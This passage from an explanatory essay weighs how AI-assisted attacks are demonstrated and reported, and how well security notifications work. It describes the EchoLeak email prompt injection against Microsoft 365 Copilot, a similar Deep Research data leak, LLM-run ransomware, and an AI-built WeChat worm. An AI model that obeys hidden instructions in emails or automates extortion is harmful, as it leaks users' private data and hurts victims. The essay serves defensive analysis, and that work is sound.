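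Some of the failures would have mattered to a criminal. The larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files. The smaller one refused less often but implemented the specified encryption method correctly in only one of eight cases, and a few of its mistakes could have made the files impossible to recover.

The researchers put the cost at about $0.70 a run and inferred "a fundamental economic shift" in extortion. But they assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer. Their prototype didn't spread to other machines, gain extra privileges or try to evade security software, and they didn't model negotiation or payment. The $0.70 therefore leaves out large parts of a ransomware gang's work.

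The ransomware attack reportedly left few of the usual traces, such as bursts of disk activity. But in the one run examined closely, the program encrypted only nine files. Any ransomware that encrypted so few files would leave few traces, whether or not a language model had written it.

Real cases soon supported the narrower claim that a model can carry out most of an extortion attack. That same August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model against at least 17 organisations. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* says the ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. However, the criminal used a commercial coding assistant and did not release a program that ran by itself.

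A closer match came in July 2026, when Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an attack it named JadePuffer. A language model broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and encrypted a company's production database. This was a real-world instance of what both the GPT-4 experiment and the New York prototype had shown in tests. However, ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. The model recovered from one failed login in 31 seconds. The victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying, because the encryption key was random. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears to be one often used as an example in online explanations, so the attacker may have had no way to collect a ransom.

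The claim that such attacks would change the economics of ransomware has less support. Tony Anscombe of ESET, interviewed in Computer Weekly's *ESET*, said that mainstream criminals weren't yet using tools like the prototype because badly secured remote-access systems gave them easier ways in. He also worried that criminals could take apart and reuse the prototype, which Raz and colleagues had uploaded to VirusTotal. That upload is hard to reconcile with their written statement that they released no usable samples.

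### One email to Copilot

EchoLeak is the closest real counterpart to the white-text attack. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. The attacker needed no account or password (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question later. Copilot could then retrieve the email along with other documents, follow the email's hidden instructions and pass data to the attacker. The attack also got past several defences that Microsoft had built against such attacks, so it reached the third stage.

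Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, called this very slow. He said it was partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. It eventually fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings in June.

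Here the demonstration almost certainly caused the fix. Microsoft apparently did not know about the flaw until it received a private report, and it fixed the flaw before the public heard of it. The prospect of publication may also have contributed.

Specialists still disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Neither score measures how often the attack succeeds or how likely anyone is to use it.

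Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That statement deserves some weight because Microsoft runs the service and can look for traces. Customers usually can't check for themselves, and in some attacks of this kind the stolen data leaves from the provider's servers without passing through the customer's network. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of somebody "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a product in use, which is odd because, by their own account, only the researchers had used the attack.

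Gruss inferred that other AI agents would have the same weakness, since they too mix trusted instructions and untrusted text in one "thought process". The inference held when researchers later used an email with hidden instructions to make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, connected to a Gmail account, send out private data. They reported that this worked every time in repeated tests. But the prediction was a fairly safe one. On the day Aim published, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

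Gruss's claim about customers was weaker. He told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into production, but Aim was selling protection for agents at the time. The security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed from 2025 onwards were worried about prompt injection but still keen to adopt the technology for most of their work.

### A worm on three phones

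A worm is malicious software that spreads from one device to the next by itself. On 8 September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, published a demonstration of one that spread through calls on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app. In Calif's *WeWorm* (2026), an Android phone calls an iPhone and takes over its WeChat account while it is still ringing, so the victim doesn't need to answer. The iPhone then does the same to another Android phone. The attacker has to be on the victim's friend list, but can get around this by first taking over a friend's account.

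There is good reason to believe the attack worked, even though Calif withheld the technical details and TNW didn't test it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, confirmed the flaw, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the US National Security Agency, reviewed the research before publication. Tencent said it had fixed the problem on its servers for all users and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*. Unlike Microsoft, Tencent published no advisory. Calif wouldn't say whether Tencent had repaired the flaw or only blocked this way of using it, so defenders can't tell whether a variation of the attack would still work.

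Calif's claims about AI need more care. The company says its team used AI to find the flaw and write the first exploit in about two days, then build the worm in one more week. But according to its own timeline, the team learned of the flaw on 23 July, completed the first exploit on 30 July and had the finished worm on 11 August, nearly three weeks after it started. The shorter figures may count only working time, but Calif's post doesn't say so. Either way, Calif is comparing its speed with its own estimate that such a worm used to take a larger team months. Nobody has tested how long a similar team would take with the same flaw without AI.

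Calif's demonstration is poor evidence for its further claim that AI is putting such attacks within reach of less skilled people, because highly skilled people carried it out. They had written special instructions to guide the AI through messaging apps, and their chief executive, Thai Duong, told *The New York Times* that they had to "babysit the entire process". Calif did show that experts with AI can quickly attack an app with over a billion users. JadePuffer is better evidence about lower skill because a language model did most of the technical work, though it used old flaws and ordinary techniques.

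The largest inference was Nguyen's claim that the worm could reach hundreds of millions of devices within hours. Using three phones, Calif showed that the attack could spread from one victim to the next, as a worm must, and could cross between iOS and Android. Calif could hardly have tested more without attacking strangers. But the speed of a real outbreak would also depend on how often the exploit failed, how many people had vulnerable versions, and how soon Tencent noticed and blocked the flood of strange calls. Tencent blocked the attack centrally 35 days after Calif reported the flaw, but it would presumably have acted faster if the worm had been spreading.

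Within a week, Sabin (2026) cited the worm in *The agents that could take over the internet* as one reason to take seriously a forecast that swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet. WeChat is a single app, and its owner can change it for everyone at once. The internet has no such owner, but it also runs on many different kinds of software, and a flaw in one doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

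## Does showing an attack get more flaws fixed than describing it?

Unlike the Jeep hack and other famous demonstrations, a controlled trial can separate the effect of a working attack from that of publicity. Researchers send near-identical messages to randomly chosen groups, some with a demonstration and others with only a description, and count who fixes the flaw. A team at Delft University of Technology did this in late 2016 for a flaw unrelated to AI. Recipients of the demonstration didn't clearly fix more than recipients of the description. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and most people who were sent the demonstration never looked at it.

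Other field experiments have varied a message's detail, sender, wording and delivery method. In most of them, sending a message helped a little, but changing it made little difference.

### Letting people attack themselves

Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017), in *Make Notifications Great Again*, studied nameservers, the machines that translate domain names such as example.com into internet addresses. Some nameservers let anyone change their records by sending a single correctly formatted packet of data. An attacker could use this to point a bank's domain at a fake copy of its website, or to divert a company's incoming email. This attack is called zone poisoning and is unrelated to the poisoning of training data.

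A scan of the internet that autumn had found 5,738 addresses with vulnerable nameservers, and the team worked with the 4,149 that served domains in active use. They ran three successive campaigns. In campaign 1 they wrote to the nameserver operators. In campaign 2 they wrote to the domain owners, who are typically the operators' customers and have more to lose, and suggested they ask the operator for a fix. In campaign 3 they wrote to the companies whose networks hosted the nameservers, such as internet providers.

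Each campaign had three randomly assigned groups. The first got no message. The second got a plain-text email that explained the flaw, listed the recipient's vulnerable systems and described the remedy. The third got the same email plus a link to a website where recipients could safely attack their own systems. When they entered one of their domains, the site added a harmless record that disappeared after ten minutes. If that worked, anyone on the internet could have changed the domain's other records too. A code in each link stopped visitors from trying this on other people's systems.

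Even the standard email reported that the researchers had tested the recipient's own nameserver and found it vulnerable. The trial therefore compared being told about a successful test with being able to repeat it. It didn't compare a demonstration with a general warning like the bulletin the administrator received from the industry association.

| Campaign | No message | Standard email | Email with demonstration | Gap between the two emails (95% interval) |
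|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nameserver operators, after 19 days | 5.0% | 14.2% | 18.4% | +4.1 points (−2 to +10) |
| 2: domain owners, after 19 days | 4.6% | 12.2% | 10.1% | −2.1 points (−7 to +3) |
| 3: network operators, after 13 days | 3.3% | 8.1% | 14.6% | +6.5 points (0 to +13) |

The first three percentage columns show remediation rates. Cetin and colleagues don't report the intervals, which are calculated from their published rates and group sizes. They write at one point that the demonstration "did not make a difference", but in their abstract they write, more carefully, that they found no evidence of a difference.

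Campaign 1 was too small to establish whether the demonstration link worked better than the standard email. It compared 267 contacts who got the link with 260 who got the email. With groups that small, a gap of 4.1 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. Ten points would be a big improvement, since the standard email beat no message by only about nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.1 points, the researchers would have needed roughly 1,250 reachable contacts in each group, nearly five times as many as they had.

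The other two campaigns had opposite results. Three small comparisons could easily differ this much by chance, so they don't establish that demonstrations work on network operators and not on domain owners. In a statistical model that combined the campaigns, the estimated odds of a fix were about 24% higher for recipients who got the link, with an interval from 4% lower to 61% higher. If 14% of a group would have fixed the flaw after a standard email, about 17% would have done so with the link, plausibly between 13% and 21%. These results fit a small benefit best and no benefit nearly as well, but they don't fit a doubling of the remediation rate.

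The paper contains a clear error: it prints identical test statistics for campaigns 1 and 2, although their results differ. I roughly recalculated chi-squared (a measure of how far the groups differ) from the published rates for message against no message. The value is about 41 in campaign 1, which matches the printed 41.1, and about 15 in campaign 2, so the authors probably copied the first campaign's figures into the second. The conclusions still hold, because even a value of 15 would rarely occur by chance, and the difference between the two emails in campaign 2 isn't significant either way.

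The comparison between sending a message and sending none also has a problem. The team dropped contacts they couldn't reach from the two emailed groups, which shrank from 669 to 267 and from 657 to 260, but they couldn't do the same for the group they never emailed. Operators with a working email address probably look after their servers better, so the true benefit of a message may well be less than nine points. The comparison between the two emails is fairer, since both groups lost about 60% of their members.

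### Few recipients looked

In campaign 1, 70% of the demonstration emails and 68% of the standard emails bounced. The researchers tried again with the address that internet standards recommend for reporting abuse, but more than 80% of those emails bounced too. Fewer first emails bounced in campaign 2 (45% of demonstration emails and 36% of standard emails) and campaign 3 (12% and 5%). The network operators contacted in campaign 3 were therefore the easiest to reach, although they often had to pass the message on to a customer who could fix the problem.

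Only 12% of nameserver operators, 7% of domain owners and 15% of network operators who received the link visited the site. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a demonstration and provides much less evidence about the effect of seeing one.

After 19 days, almost 60% of the people in campaign 1 who visited the site had fixed the flaw, compared with around 10% of those who didn't visit. Cetin and colleagues think the more likely explanation is self-selection, because the people who clicked were already more willing to act. Some may have fixed the flaw before visiting, since the email also offered the site as a way to check a repair.

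The trial's results can't settle this. Only 12% of the group visited, so if seeing the demonstration had raised every visitor's chance of fixing the flaw by 50 percentage points, the whole group's rate would have risen by about six points. The observed rise of 4.1 points is compatible with an effect that large, but also with no effect.

An experiment without a live demonstration gives better evidence for self-selection. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, emailed website owners a link to a written report about a flaw that exposed their source code. In one group, they could tell who had opened the email. Of those who opened both the email and the report, 74% fixed the flaw, compared with 24% of those who opened only the email. The report's instructions may have helped, but the gap is about as large as the one in Delft even though nobody had watched an attack.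 People who click on a security link probably already differ from those who don't.

Even the visitors in Delft didn't always see the attack work. Nameserver operators made 192 attempts on the site and 88 failed, often because they typed the nameserver's name instead of one of the nameserver's domains. The site then showed them a page about an unsuccessful attempt, and some may have left thinking they were safe.

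### The trouble with a stranger's link

Security-conscious readers have good reason not to click emailed links. Stock and colleagues surveyed the owners they had contacted, and distrust was a common theme in the 193 responses. Some owners had searched for the university to make sure the email wasn't phishing. One said he wouldn't have acted without "something verifiable inside of the e-mail".

A sender can tell recipients how to check the claim with tools they already trust. Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, did this in a trial with hacked German websites. The attackers had set up the sites to send some visitors from search engines to fake pharmacies and similar sites, while anyone who typed in the address saw the normal page. The researchers' email told owners to search for their own site with the "site:" operator,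 which limits results to a single domain, so that the fraudulent pages would show up.

Every version of the email contained this instruction, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. It didn't work for everyone. When the researchers later interviewed 42 owners who hadn't fixed their sites, four said they couldn't reproduce the problem, and one of the four hadn't read the instructions carefully enough.

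### Does more detail help?

If recipients won't follow a link, the sender can put everything in the email. Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested this in *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016) by notifying network operators about three kinds of problem: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls that left a gap for traffic using IPv6 (the newer internet address system), and servers that attackers could use to flood other machines with traffic. Some operators got a short email, some got a short email with a link to more information, and some got a long email with all the information.

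The long email did best for the control systems and the firewalls. After two days, its remediation rate was more than one and a half times that of the short emails. The lead then shrank, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. No version had a detectable effect for the flooding servers, perhaps because their operators had ignored earlier campaigns about the same problem.

Li and colleagues counted an operator as having acted if it fixed at least one machine, and operators often left others vulnerable. Most of the emails' effect came within a few days. A month later, the researchers wrote again to half of those who hadn't responded, but the second email had no effect. In Stock and colleagues' study, a reminder after two weeks may have helped slightly. The emailed groups' lead over the group without a message grew from 7 to 11 points over the next two weeks, but all the emailed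 groups got the reminder, so there is no comparison group to confirm that it caused the increase. A second reminder brought no further gain.

Other results on the effect of detail conflict. Cetin and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vasek and Moore in which owners of hacked websites cleaned up more often after a detailed report than after no notice, while a minimal notice did no better than none. Each group had only about 50 sites. In earlier work, Stock and colleagues found lower remediation rates when they put the technical details in the email and removed the link.

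That earlier work, *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), also shows that a report's content can matter little when few people read it. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, and only 2,064 (5.8%) reached a reader. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. Even if the reports had persuaded every reader, most of the vulnerable sites would have stayed as they were.

### Six emails and a digital signature

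In the 2018 experiment, Stock and colleagues compared six kinds of email across over 24,000 website domains. The domains had one of two flaws. Some exposed files from Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, and those files could reveal passwords. The others ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. The table shows the share fixed after six weeks.

| Type of email | Exposed Git files | Outdated WordPress |
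|---|---|---|
| No email | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Plain text from a named researcher | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| The same with a digital signature | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Plain text from "Vulnerability Notification" | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Formatted, with an attached logo | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| Formatted, with a logo loaded from the researchers' server | 24.2% | 15.8% |
| Friendly request for the right person to contact | 20.4% | 15.9% |

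For the Git flaw, all six emails led to more fixes than sending no email. For the WordPress flaw, only the email from "Vulnerability Notification" clearly did. No email stood out from all the others for either flaw. The digital signature, which proves that a message came from its stated address, had no visible benefit. One likely reason is that most recipients had never heard of the university, which a signature can't change.

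The differences between the two flaws are much larger than those between the emails. Git users tend to be developers, whereas almost anyone can install WordPress. WordPress also updates itself by default, so the sites still running an old version may have been neglected. When the researchers contacted 360 WordPress owners who had viewed the report and done nothing, only 15 replied, and six of them didn't think the fix was necessary.

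Spam filters probably stopped many of the emails. In the group whose logo loaded from the researchers' server, about 10% of the Git domains with Google mail showed a sign that someone had opened the email, compared with 37% for most other providers.

### Who should send it?

Stock and colleagues conclude that trust in the sender significantly influences whether a notification succeeds. In their survey, 14 respondents mentioned that they didn't know the sender or that it lacked a reputation, which supports this conclusion. But their experiment doesn't support it, because neither the signature nor the change of name made a clear difference. Hennig and colleagues describe an earlier trial of abuse reports that also found no difference between reports from an individual researcher, a university and an anti-malware organisation.

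Google is much better known than any of these. In Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019), *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, researchers from Google and two universities told website owners about faulty encryption settings. Some owners received an email from the University of California, Berkeley, and others received a message from Google through Search Console, a free service that website owners sign up for. In a survey with only 65 respondents, recipients of Google's messages rated them more trustworthy, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.3 for the university's. A direct comparison found no significant difference in how many sites fixed their settings. A second analysis, which adjusted for other differences between the sites, suggested that both kinds of message helped by similar amounts.

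That result helps correct earlier work on hijacked websites, in which owners alerted through Search Console cleaned up about 80% of the time. Zeng and colleagues found that sites registered with Search Console were 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely to fix three of the four problems, whether or not anybody wrote to them. As with the Delft visitors, people who have signed up for help are more likely to act anyway.

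Hennig and colleagues used senders with some authority. Between April 2022 and November 2023, they had 581 owners of hacked websites notified by a university, by one of two large hosting companies, or by the German government's computer emergency response team. Another 205 owners got no message. In the eight weeks after the first email, 42% of the notified sites were cleaned up. Clean-up took an average of 40 to 42 days for the three senders and 52 days without a message. The differences between the senders weren't significant.

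One might have expected the hosting companies to do better, because they wrote to their own customers, who presumably recognised the name. But this also means that owners weren't randomly assigned to senders, and the customers of two big hosting companies may differ from other owners. The interviews suggest that official status can even make an email less credible. One owner had never heard of the government team, and another found it implausible that a federal office would check unimportant websites for free, and took the email for spam.

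So a famous partner won't necessarily solve the problem for an unknown researcher. It matters more whether the message goes straight to someone who can act on it. In campaign 1 of the Delft trial, 16% of the nameserver operators who received an email fixed the flaw, compared with 11% when the email went to their customers. Li and colleagues found a sharper contrast for the firewall problem. Two days after their emails, 9.8% of the operators who had received the long version directly had fixed something, compared with 3.1% when the researchers went through national response teams outside the US and 1.4% when they asked US-CERT, the American team, to pass the reports on. The US-CERT group did no better than operators who had heard nothing, and the researchers suspect that US-CERT never forwarded the reports.

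Post and telephone reach some people whom email doesn't. Stock and colleagues tried both, along with social media, web forms and hand-picked email addresses, on 364 domains whose owners hadn't reacted to the main campaign. Five of the 20 Git owners they phoned opened the report, as did seven of the 30 they wrote to by post. None of the 91 owners who got another email did. But the effort took about 60 hours and led to only 19 fixes. That much work per fix is impractical for thousands of websites, though it might be reasonable for a dangerous flaw at a dozen hospitals.

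### Wording and consequences

Zeng and colleagues also compared two explanations of one of the encryption problems, one emphasising the harm to the website's visitors and the other explaining the technical fault. For two other problems, they compared a general subject line with a specific one. They found no significant difference in either comparison, or between messages in English and messages in the owner's own language. Li and colleagues had seen worse results from translated messages, perhaps because recipients were suspicious of an American university that wrote to them in German or Dutch.

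The German trial randomly assigned each owner one of three wordings. The neutral version mentioned no consequences, another warned that the hosting company could block the site or take other action, and the third warned of damage to the site's reputation. Average time to clean-up was 43, 40 and 39 days respectively. Each average is uncertain by four or five days, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either warning. (Whether frightening messages change behaviour in general is a separate question, with a much larger literature.)

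An experiment by Maaß and colleagues is the main exception. They told German website owners that their use of Google Analytics lacked a privacy protection. Hennig and colleagues report that between 34% and 76% of owners fixed the problem, depending on the sender, the wording and the channel. Messages from a university's law group that mentioned the legal position did significantly better than messages from its computer scientists, and letters did better than emails. The owners faced a possible fine under data protection law. Hennig and colleagues wanted to test a legal warning too, but found only vague legal grounds for holding the victims of a website hack liable.

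Zeng and colleagues tested whether messages help when site owners already face a certain consequence. In 2017 Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop trusting certificates issued by Symantec. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. From April 2018, visitors to a site with one of these certificates would see a full-page warning. A few weeks before the deadline, the researchers sent messages to 665 affected sites and none to 50 others. About 90% of the sites in both groups had replaced the certificate within 40 days. With the deadline so close, most sites acted without a message, so the messages could add very little, though the trial could have missed a small effect because the comparison group had only 50 sites.

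Researchers didn't randomly assign the deadline, so the result can't be compared directly with the 7% to 34% of notified sites that fixed their other encryption problems. Still, the difference is large, and it makes sense that owners act when their visitors are about to be locked out. Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied a stronger measure, quarantine, in which a vulnerable system stays cut off until its owner has fixed it. According to Hennig and colleagues, quarantine can raise remediation rates. Only somebody who controls the connection can impose it, which excludes most people who discover flaws.

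### What carries over to AI threats

None of these experiments tested a message about an AI threat. Many of the recipients weren't practitioners, especially among the website owners, some of whom ran small businesses and rarely thought about their sites. The nameserver and network operators most closely resemble the administrator with her three messages.

The findings about delivery probably apply to her as well. An email about an AI assistant can also be blocked by spam filters or lost among phishing and sales pitches, and it won't help if it reaches someone who can't change the assistant's settings.

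The findings about remediation carry over less well to AI threats. In all of these trials, the researchers could detect the flaw from outside, tell a particular owner about it, recommend a known fix, and check later whether the owner had applied it. But outsiders usually can't see which files a company's AI assistant can open. The customer's part of the remedy, such as switching off file search, may also be more burdensome than changing a nameserver setting. Remediation rates for AI threats could therefore be lower than in these experiments, even if everyone reads and believes the message.

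A demonstration could still be more useful for AI threats than it was in Delft. Demonstrations are best at overcoming disbelief, and an operator whose own nameserver had just failed a test may not have doubted the problem much. Seeing an outsider succeed could correct practitioners who misjudge how much access an attack on AI requires, though it wouldn't give them more time or authority to act.

The administrator could test the white-text attack without clicking on anything. She could email herself a hidden sentence telling the assistant to end its next answer with the word "banana", and then ask it to summarise her mail. If the word appears, she knows that her assistant follows instructions hidden in an email. If it doesn't, the assistant may still be vulnerable, because it might obey a different wording, or the same wording on another try. A message that proposes this test should say so,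 or it will falsely reassure people whose assistants are vulnerable.

The Delft trial also has little bearing on demonstrations sent to a product's maker, such as the private report that led Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. A large software maker employs people to reproduce reported attacks, so a working example saves them effort. Makers of AI services also have some of the power that the browser companies used against Symantec's certificates, because they can set a date after which a risky feature stops working unless the customer changes a setting.

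Recipients can also use a demonstration to recognise a false report, an advantage that counting fixes doesn't measure. Cetin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Canali and colleagues rented websites from 22 hosting companies and sent some false complaints about the sites. Three of the companies suspended an account without any actual evidence.

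## Do frightening messages change what people do about security?

Frightening messages move people modestly towards the protective step they recommend, and they work better when they also explain why the step is effective. Most of the experiments behind these findings are about health, and more than half of the samples were made up of university students. Research on computer security has found broadly similar results, but it relies mostly on questionnaires given to ordinary computer users, so it offers only indirect guidance on warning practitioners.

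The trial with hacked German websites was too small to show whether mentioning consequences helps a little. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, enough to detect a modest average effect. Most of the work on security draws on two theories.

### Two theories of fear

Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* (Haag, Siponen and Liu, 2021) describes the revised version, in which people who learn of a threat make two judgements. In the threat appraisal, they weigh the rewards of carrying on as before against how bad and how likely the harm would be. In the coping appraisal, they weigh the drawbacks of a protective step against how well it would work and whether they could carry it out. They become motivated to protect themselves if the harm seems to outweigh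 the rewards and the step seems worth taking despite its drawbacks.

The administrator with the AI assistant might answer the theory's six questions like this:

| Question | Name in the theory | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Severity | The assistant could leak the payroll files |
| How likely is it to happen to us? | Vulnerability | The assistant reads mail from strangers every day |
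| What do we gain by ignoring it? | Maladaptive rewards | A free afternoon and no complaints |
| Would the remedy work? | Response efficacy | The assistant can't leak files it can't open |
| Can I do it? | Self-efficacy | She knows the setting but may need permission |
| What would it cost? | Response cost | Colleagues would lose a useful search |

People need a minimum level of concern before they will consider a remedy, but they don't have to feel afraid. In Rogers's revised theory, fear matters only indirectly, by making the threat seem more severe. The administrator could read the bulletin calmly and still change the setting.

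Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, describes how frightening messages fail. Readers ignore the message if they find the threat trivial. If they find it serious and think they can do something about it, they try to control the danger, for instance by limiting what an AI assistant can open. If the threat seems large and the remedy useless or out of reach, they control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the problem or decide that the sender is exaggerating. Wall and Buche (2017) point out in *To Fear or Not to Fear?* that such reactions can make the danger worse.

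Both theories predict that a message works better when it includes a believable remedy. Based on Witte's model, many researchers also expect a frightening message without a remedy to backfire, leaving people less protected than no message would.

### How large is the effect?

The broadest evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by d = 0.29, meaning the groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

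Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they told people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when they did not. The effect was also larger for messages that recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated (0.43), than for those that recommended an ongoing one, such as exercising (0.21).

More fear didn't clearly help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the difference between high and moderate fear was −0.05 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear has a maximum useful level. But the interval includes both a moderate gain and a moderate loss, so it's safer to conclude that nobody has shown that terrifying messages work better than worrying ones.

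Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm raised intentions to act, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42). The effect on behaviour was clearer when messages also stressed the reader's own risk (0.24 to 0.63).

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined two kinds of reassurance separately. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the remedy works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could carry out the remedy, or how to do it, made no clear difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without). However, only one of the studies varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, which weakens the second finding.

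About 80% of the messages in that analysis were about health. The effect was 0.52 for messages about vaccines, disease and weight, but only 0.06 for those about environmental and social issues. Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar effects for health and other topics (0.28 and 0.31), so it is unclear how much smaller, if at all, the effect of security messages should be.

The choice of participants may matter more. Of the 248 samples, 145 were of university students, and their average effect was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for the general population. A rough comparison using the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this difference, which is only suggestive because the meta-analysis included many such comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat the difference as unimportant because the two intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real.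 A sender who isn't writing to students should probably expect a smaller effect than the headline figure.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. The effect was positive even without any reassurance about the remedy. These results are strong evidence against the idea that fear without a remedy usually does harm.

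Some experiments in their collection fit Witte's model. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect (−0.01) when efficacy was low and a large effect (0.81) when it was high. In a small study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, the effects were −0.60 and 1.40. But that study's low-efficacy message said that getting help would probably be difficult, which is more discouraging than not mentioning a remedy. An experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux had the opposite result, with the largest effect (1.42) in the group that received no reassurance. Most of these groups had only 20 to 40 people, so large swings in both directions are unsurprising.

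Other health researchers reject fear appeals entirely or almost entirely. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy, and only six qualified. They concluded that threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high, with an effect of 0.31. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite their overall estimate for behaviour, 0.11, which came from eight comparisons and was not statistically significant. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus among health researchers that messages about effective remedies work better than threatening ones.

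Researchers disagree about how often fear appeals work. When Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that they work only in very rare cases, at least seven groups of researchers published comments, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Tannenbaum and colleagues had plenty of data because they averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but that average can't show that people acted. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which left six studies, too few to show that threat is useless when efficacy is low. Both sides agree that a frightening message should come with a remedy that works.

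### What security researchers have found

One of two meta-analyses on computer security, *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* by Mou, Cohen and colleagues, combined 92 studies. People's beliefs that a protective measure works and that they can carry it out had the largest average effects on security behaviour. How severe they thought the threat was also mattered. The evidence was mixed on whether feeling vulnerable did, and there was no support for an effect of the time, effort or money the measure takes. Protection motivation theory's predictions generally held less well in workplaces than in people's private lives.

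*Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) drew on 383 studies. Efficacy was again a better predictor than threat of people's motivation to protect themselves. The rewards of ignoring advice, such as saving time, strongly reduced that motivation and made defensive reactions more likely. Response cost again appeared not to matter, though Lowry and colleagues qualify this with "as currently measured".

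That qualification matters to practitioners because the IBM developers who build AI agents often named cost as an obstacle. Office workers who install a free anti-spyware program pay almost nothing, so a survey of them may well find that cost is irrelevant, but that result doesn't justify ignoring the cost of restricting an agent.

Surveys also can't show what a message would achieve. Of the 67 security papers that Haag and colleagues reviewed, 76% used a single survey and only 22% gave participants a fear appeal. People who believe that a password manager works are more likely to plan to use one, but they may believe it because they already use one, so telling other people that it works might not have the same effect. This could explain why confidence in one's own ability is a good predictor in the security surveys, while reassuring people of their ability had no clear added effect in Bigsby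 and Albarracín's experiments.

In five of the 67 papers, people who felt more vulnerable were less motivated to protect themselves. They may have been fatalistic, or people who had already decided to protect themselves may have felt safer because of that decision. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wall and Buche list further contradictions. Some studies found that belief that the remedy works was among the strongest influences on people's intentions, while others found no effect or a slightly negative one. Confidence can even reduce protection, because people who trust their own judgement may feel they don't need the recommended tool. An experienced analyst who is sure she would spot a malicious email might reason the same way about an AI assistant, although the assistant may read hidden text that she can't see.

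It is unclear whether security messages frighten people. In the one brain-scanning study that Haag and colleagues review, messages about security threats produced no sign of fear. They also question the questionnaires usually used to measure fear. One relied partly on the statement "My computer has a serious malware problem", which expresses a belief about a computer rather than a feeling. Lowry and colleagues report that fear matters more than perceived threat, but some of that "fear" may therefore be ordinary concern.

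### Concrete and abstract threats

The wording of the messages may explain some of the contradictions. *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security* (Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments that compared general messages with specific ones. It starts from construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in general terms and about close ones in detail. A message about "threats to information assets" therefore feels more remote than one about an email that could arrive this afternoon.

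The concrete messages produced more fear and more motivation to act than the abstract ones, and they also increased actual compliance. Because these experiments measured compliance, they are more informative than most of the security literature. Abstract messages may still work, since the experiments show only that concrete ones work better.

Schuetz and colleagues also ran the same experiment with employees and with private users. The employees reported more fear and more motivation than the private users, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This needn't contradict the finding by Mou and colleagues that the theory holds less well at work, because employees can be more motivated on average even if their beliefs about a threat predict their motivation less closely.

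### The blackout film

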